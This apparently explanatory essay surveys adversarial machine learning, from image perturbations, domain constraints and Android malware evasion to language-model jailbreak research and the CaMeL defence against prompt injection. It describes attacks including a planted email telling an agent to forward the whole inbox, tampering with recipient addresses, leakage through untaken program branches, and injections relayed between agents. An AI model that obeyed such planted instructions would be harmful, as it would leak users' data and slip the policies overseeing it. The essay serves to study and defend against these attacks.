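Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen. Viewers notice but don't mind as long as they can follow the match. A spammer can write each message from scratch instead of altering an existing one.

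Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that gave the attacker a random input and allowed only a small change to it. They looked for a real product where an attacker would have to keep its changes invisible, and found none. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, but if that fails it can usually try an obvious one. The usual measures of distance are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most pictures it is a large change by these measures.

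Attackers often have easier options too. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. The car's designers already have to deal with missing signs, because the wind sometimes blows them over. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can coat the number plate with a spray meant to overexpose it in photographs. If the spray works, a human reviewer can't read the plate either.

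A defence against small changes may give little protection against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues showed this by testing the best such defence then available for handwritten digits. Its designers had trained the model to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model got every image wrong when an attack altered only the background and left the digit legible. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error within six attempts.

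An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*. In the earlier ImageNet comparison, the attacker would need about five attempts against the undefended model and three against the adversarially trained one, so the defence makes this attack easier.

One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees with part of this argument. He points out that an attacker cares about whether errors are easy to find and repeat, not only how common they are. He would choose a defence by how often attackers appear. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, a defence reduces the total number of errors when

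p × (errors it prevents on attacked inputs) > (1 − p) × (errors it adds on ordinary inputs)

where both error terms are rates. For one defence that Goodfellow considers, p has to be at least 7.1 per cent. For the adversarially trained ImageNet model, which is 17.4 percentage points worse on ordinary photographs and 36.2 points better under transfer attacks, it has to be about 32 per cent. This counts all errors as equally harmful, so the required share would be lower if an attacker's successes did more damage than ordinary mistakes.

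### The defence of small changes

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues accept that a model that resists small changes to its inputs isn't necessarily secure against real attackers. But they argue that the problem is still worth solving, because a model that fails against small changes will "almost certainly" fail against real attackers too.

If a test finds a small change to an input that makes a model fail, a real attacker who can make every small change the test allows can cause the same failure. Someone who uploads an image file can make all of these changes, because they can set every pixel. But if practical restrictions prevent an attacker from making some of them, the damaging ones may be among those, so the test failure doesn't show that the attacker can succeed.

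#### Rules that every valid input obeys

Network traffic follows protocols such as TCP and UDP, and some markers exist only in TCP. An attack that treats each feature as a freely adjustable number may produce a record of a UDP connection with one of those markers, which can't happen.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how often attacks produce inputs that break rules real data follow. They listed every possible rule of a simple form and deleted each one that a real record broke. This left more than 5,000 rules for a dataset of network connections and about 2,000 for a dataset of phishing websites. Up to 82 per cent of the inputs produced by a standard attack broke at least one rule.

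The researchers then tried to repair these inputs by changing up to a fifth of their features. Many of the repaired inputs no longer fooled the model, and its accuracy under attack rose by up to 34 per cent. For this figure, they counted inputs that still broke the rules as successes for the defender, which is reasonable because a server can check the rules without seeing the original input and reject any input that breaks them.

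The standard attack therefore overstated the danger. But Sheatsley and colleagues designed another attack that changes one feature at a time, always the one with the most influence on the model. After ten steps, at most 10 per cent of its inputs broke a rule, and nearly all of those could be repaired. For the standard attack, the figure was nearly 60 per cent. Some of the repaired inputs may no longer fool the model, but the rules still leave an attacker plenty of valid inputs to try.

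Carlini and colleagues' reply therefore holds for uploaded images, but for network traffic it needs testing with changes an attacker could really make. Enforcing learned rules also causes false alarms. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from training data alone, 1.7 per cent of the unaltered network records in the test data broke a rule. At that rate, a network with a million connections a day would have 17,000 false alarms a day.

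#### Malware that still has to work

Malware authors keep their programs working without being forced to, because a broken program is useless to them. This limits what they can submit, but their programs don't have to resemble the original.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, explain why such attacks are harder than changing pixels. A malware detector usually turns a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker can calculate which features to change, but then has to build a real program that has them. Pierazzi and colleagues set out four requirements:

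- The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically, for example by adding code but not removing any.
- The program must keep its function. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to rely on tests.
- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes must survive processing that doesn't involve machine learning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

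Some earlier attacks fail the last requirement. One only added entries to the file where an Android app declares its permissions, and a defender could detect the unused entries.

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that meets all four by transplanting code into malicious Android apps. The transplanted code may add features the attacker didn't want, so the attack has to account for them. In experiments with 170,000 apps, it evaded both a leading detector and a version hardened against attack. It produced thousands of altered apps, taking a few minutes for each on average.

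A defender may do better to look for something that no working version of the malware can avoid doing than to try to certify a detector for every program that does the same harm. Ransomware, for instance, has to overwrite or lock its victim's files at some point, whatever permissions it declares or padding it contains.

#### Physical access

An attacker who can only change objects in front of a camera can't set individual pixels. Light, distance and angle affect the picture, so a tiny change calculated for one image may have no effect when someone paints it on a sign. Here too, a model that fails against small digital changes may still withstand a real attacker.

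Physical limits don't keep the changes small, however. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the alterations researchers have made to stop signs to fool cars are easy to see, and someone could also remove the sign. At an entrance with face recognition, guards prevent some obvious disguises, but a banned visitor can still use any disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face.

These limits also depend on the image coming from the camera. If an app accepts uploaded files, an attacker can set the pixels directly.

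#### What an attacker can afford

A defender can also describe an attacker by its budget. If a change δ to the input has cost c(δ), the attacker may make any change with c(δ) ≤ ε. The small-change limit is the special case in which the cost is the length of the change. The earlier example of loan applicants introduced strategic classification. Vorobeychik (2023) points out in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that nearly all versions of strategic classification are mathematically the same problem. Hardt and colleagues studied strategic classification in 2016 with costs that made the best classifier easy to calculate.

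Suppose a college gives applicants one point for each mark on a test and two points for each extracurricular activity. Test preparation costs $100 per extra mark and an activity costs $300. With $600, an applicant can gain six points from the test or four from activities, and no mixture gains more than six. Like the bank in the earlier example, the college can raise its cutoff by that amount. In general, if each unit of feature i costs v_i and adds w_i to the score, an applicant with budget ε can gain at most

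ε × (the largest value of w_i / v_i)

The college can reduce this by giving less weight to features that are cheap to change.

Attackers' real costs are hard to determine. Vorobeychik describes the usual cost functions as highly stylised and says that strategic classification uses linear costs mainly for mathematical convenience. Attackers' budgets also differ, and a rich attacker can exceed any limit based on a typical budget.

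A cost limit also depends on what the attacker knows, because a skilled attacker can make the same change at lower cost. Pierazzi and colleagues' software could disguise malware in a few minutes of computing, and they shared it only with other researchers. If criminals obtained such a tool, they could make a wider range of changes on the same budget. Cost limits are useful for deciding which attacks to expect, but a guarantee based on them can stop holding when someone finds a less costly method.

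### Attacks on language models

With images, researchers need some rule to keep the right answer fixed. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog isn't an attack, because the model should then answer "dog". Limiting the distance from the original picture is a convenient way to ensure that the changed picture still shows a cat. But a chatbot that should never explain how to build a bomb should refuse whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt for an attacker to stay close to.

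Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Position*, argue that research on language models therefore lacks the clear limits that earlier work had. Researchers almost always allow the attacker to write anything, and sometimes to retrain the model too. They also struggle to define a successful attack. A prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text will produce a harmful answer but reveal no new weakness. Many experiments rely on a second model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can make mistakes or be fooled.

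A certificate needs a set of attacks to cover and a definition of what must not happen. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences without these. They also report that people still find better attacks than automated searches do, which makes defences hard to test thoroughly.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that researchers have simply moved from artificial problems to real ones, and could return to artificial limits. The erase-and-check certificate, for instance, restricts a jailbreak to a short addition to the prompt. Another objection is that preventing an output should be easier than giving the right answer in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless, so even the forbidden output is hard to define.

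They recommend that a paper either demonstrate a clear danger in a real system or study a narrow problem with exact rules. In 2019, Carlini, one of the authors, had defended studying small changes to images on similar grounds.

Prompt injection is a more promising case for guarantees. The attacker can still write anything, but the harm is often easy to define. For example, an assistant might send an email that its user didn't want sent. A designer can then leave the text unrestricted and limit what it can make the assistant do.

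### Limiting what a text can cause

An agent takes its instructions from a user, but it also reads emails and web pages that other people write. An outside attacker can write anything, but only in those emails and pages. The system can check this limit without an original input to compare against, because it fetched the email itself rather than receiving it from the user.

The goal in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. According to the paper, a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so the paper's designs restrict what the agent can do.

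CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, is the best-known example. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and another that reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomes it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, it works as follows:

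1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model can't call tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags the value with its origin. Before each tool call, it checks whether the security policy allows values with those tags.

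Suppose a user asks the agent to find the date of a dental appointment in an email and add it to a calendar. The program searches the mail, uses the quarantined model to extract the date and creates a calendar entry. An attacker has sent a fake email from the dentist with an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The email may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return a value. Because the program has no step that sends mail, the attacker can put a wrong date in the calendar but can't make the agent leak the inbox.

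Let q be the user's request and u the untrusted text. The guarantee is that

for every u, the system makes only tool calls that appear in the program written for q

This holds whatever the attacker knows, as a certificate against poisoning does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds the condition that the quarantined model must not control which steps the program takes. If the program uses a value from an email to choose between two branches, the attacker may be able to choose the branch, although both branches come from the planner.

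#### Harmful values in a harmless plan

The planned steps can do damage if the attacker controls the values they use. Suppose the user says, "Send the report to the address in Anna's email." The program has to send mail, so an attacker who can change the address receives the report. The tags are meant to prevent this. A policy could allow confidential files to go only to addresses in the user's contacts, and require the user's approval for any others.

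*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts the programs and network connections an agent may use. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make the agent send out private data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL can permit one email and block another, depending on where the contents and the address came from.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's tags can miss the influence of untrusted data when a branch of the program doesn't run. For example, a program might set a variable to "pay" and change it to "hold" if an invoice mentions a dispute. An attacker who leaves the dispute out of the invoice keeps the variable at "pay", and the variable carries no tag to show that the untrusted invoice decided the outcome.

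*Operationalizing CaMeL* describes a related problem with Python, which has features that make it hard to trace every influence in a program, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. These gaps weaken the protection against harmful values, but they don't let an attacker add a new tool call, because that part of the guarantee doesn't rely on tags.

The guarantee also assumes that the planning model has not been compromised. If an attacker planted a backdoor in it during training, and the user's request happens to contain the trigger, the model could write a harmful program without reading any untrusted text.

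#### The cost in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. The simpler defences were removing tools the task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. According to the paper, the loss of usefulness was "comparatively modest" and should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

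Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user says, "Do whatever my manager's email asks," the instructions are in the untrusted text, and the planner can't write the program without reading it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes the same difficulty for agents that operate a computer through its screen, which often have to see a page before they can decide what to do next. One variant of the design has the planner write one line at a time and stores the results in variables, which is more flexible than writing a complete plan.

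Attackers have another opening when several agents work together. An attacker can plant an instruction in a database that one agent reads, and that agent may pass it to a second agent in a message. If the second agent treats the message as a request from its user, the attacker's text reaches a planner after all. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to cover such attacks.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studied systems that, like CaMeL, track where data came from and restrict how agents use it. These security checks reduced usefulness more on tasks with more tool calls, and some features of how the agents were connected closely predicted the loss. Length may matter because each call is another chance for a wrongful block. If the checks wrongly block 2 per cent of tool calls, and one blocked call ruins a task, a task with five calls fails about 10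 per cent of the time and a task with fifty calls about 64 per cent.
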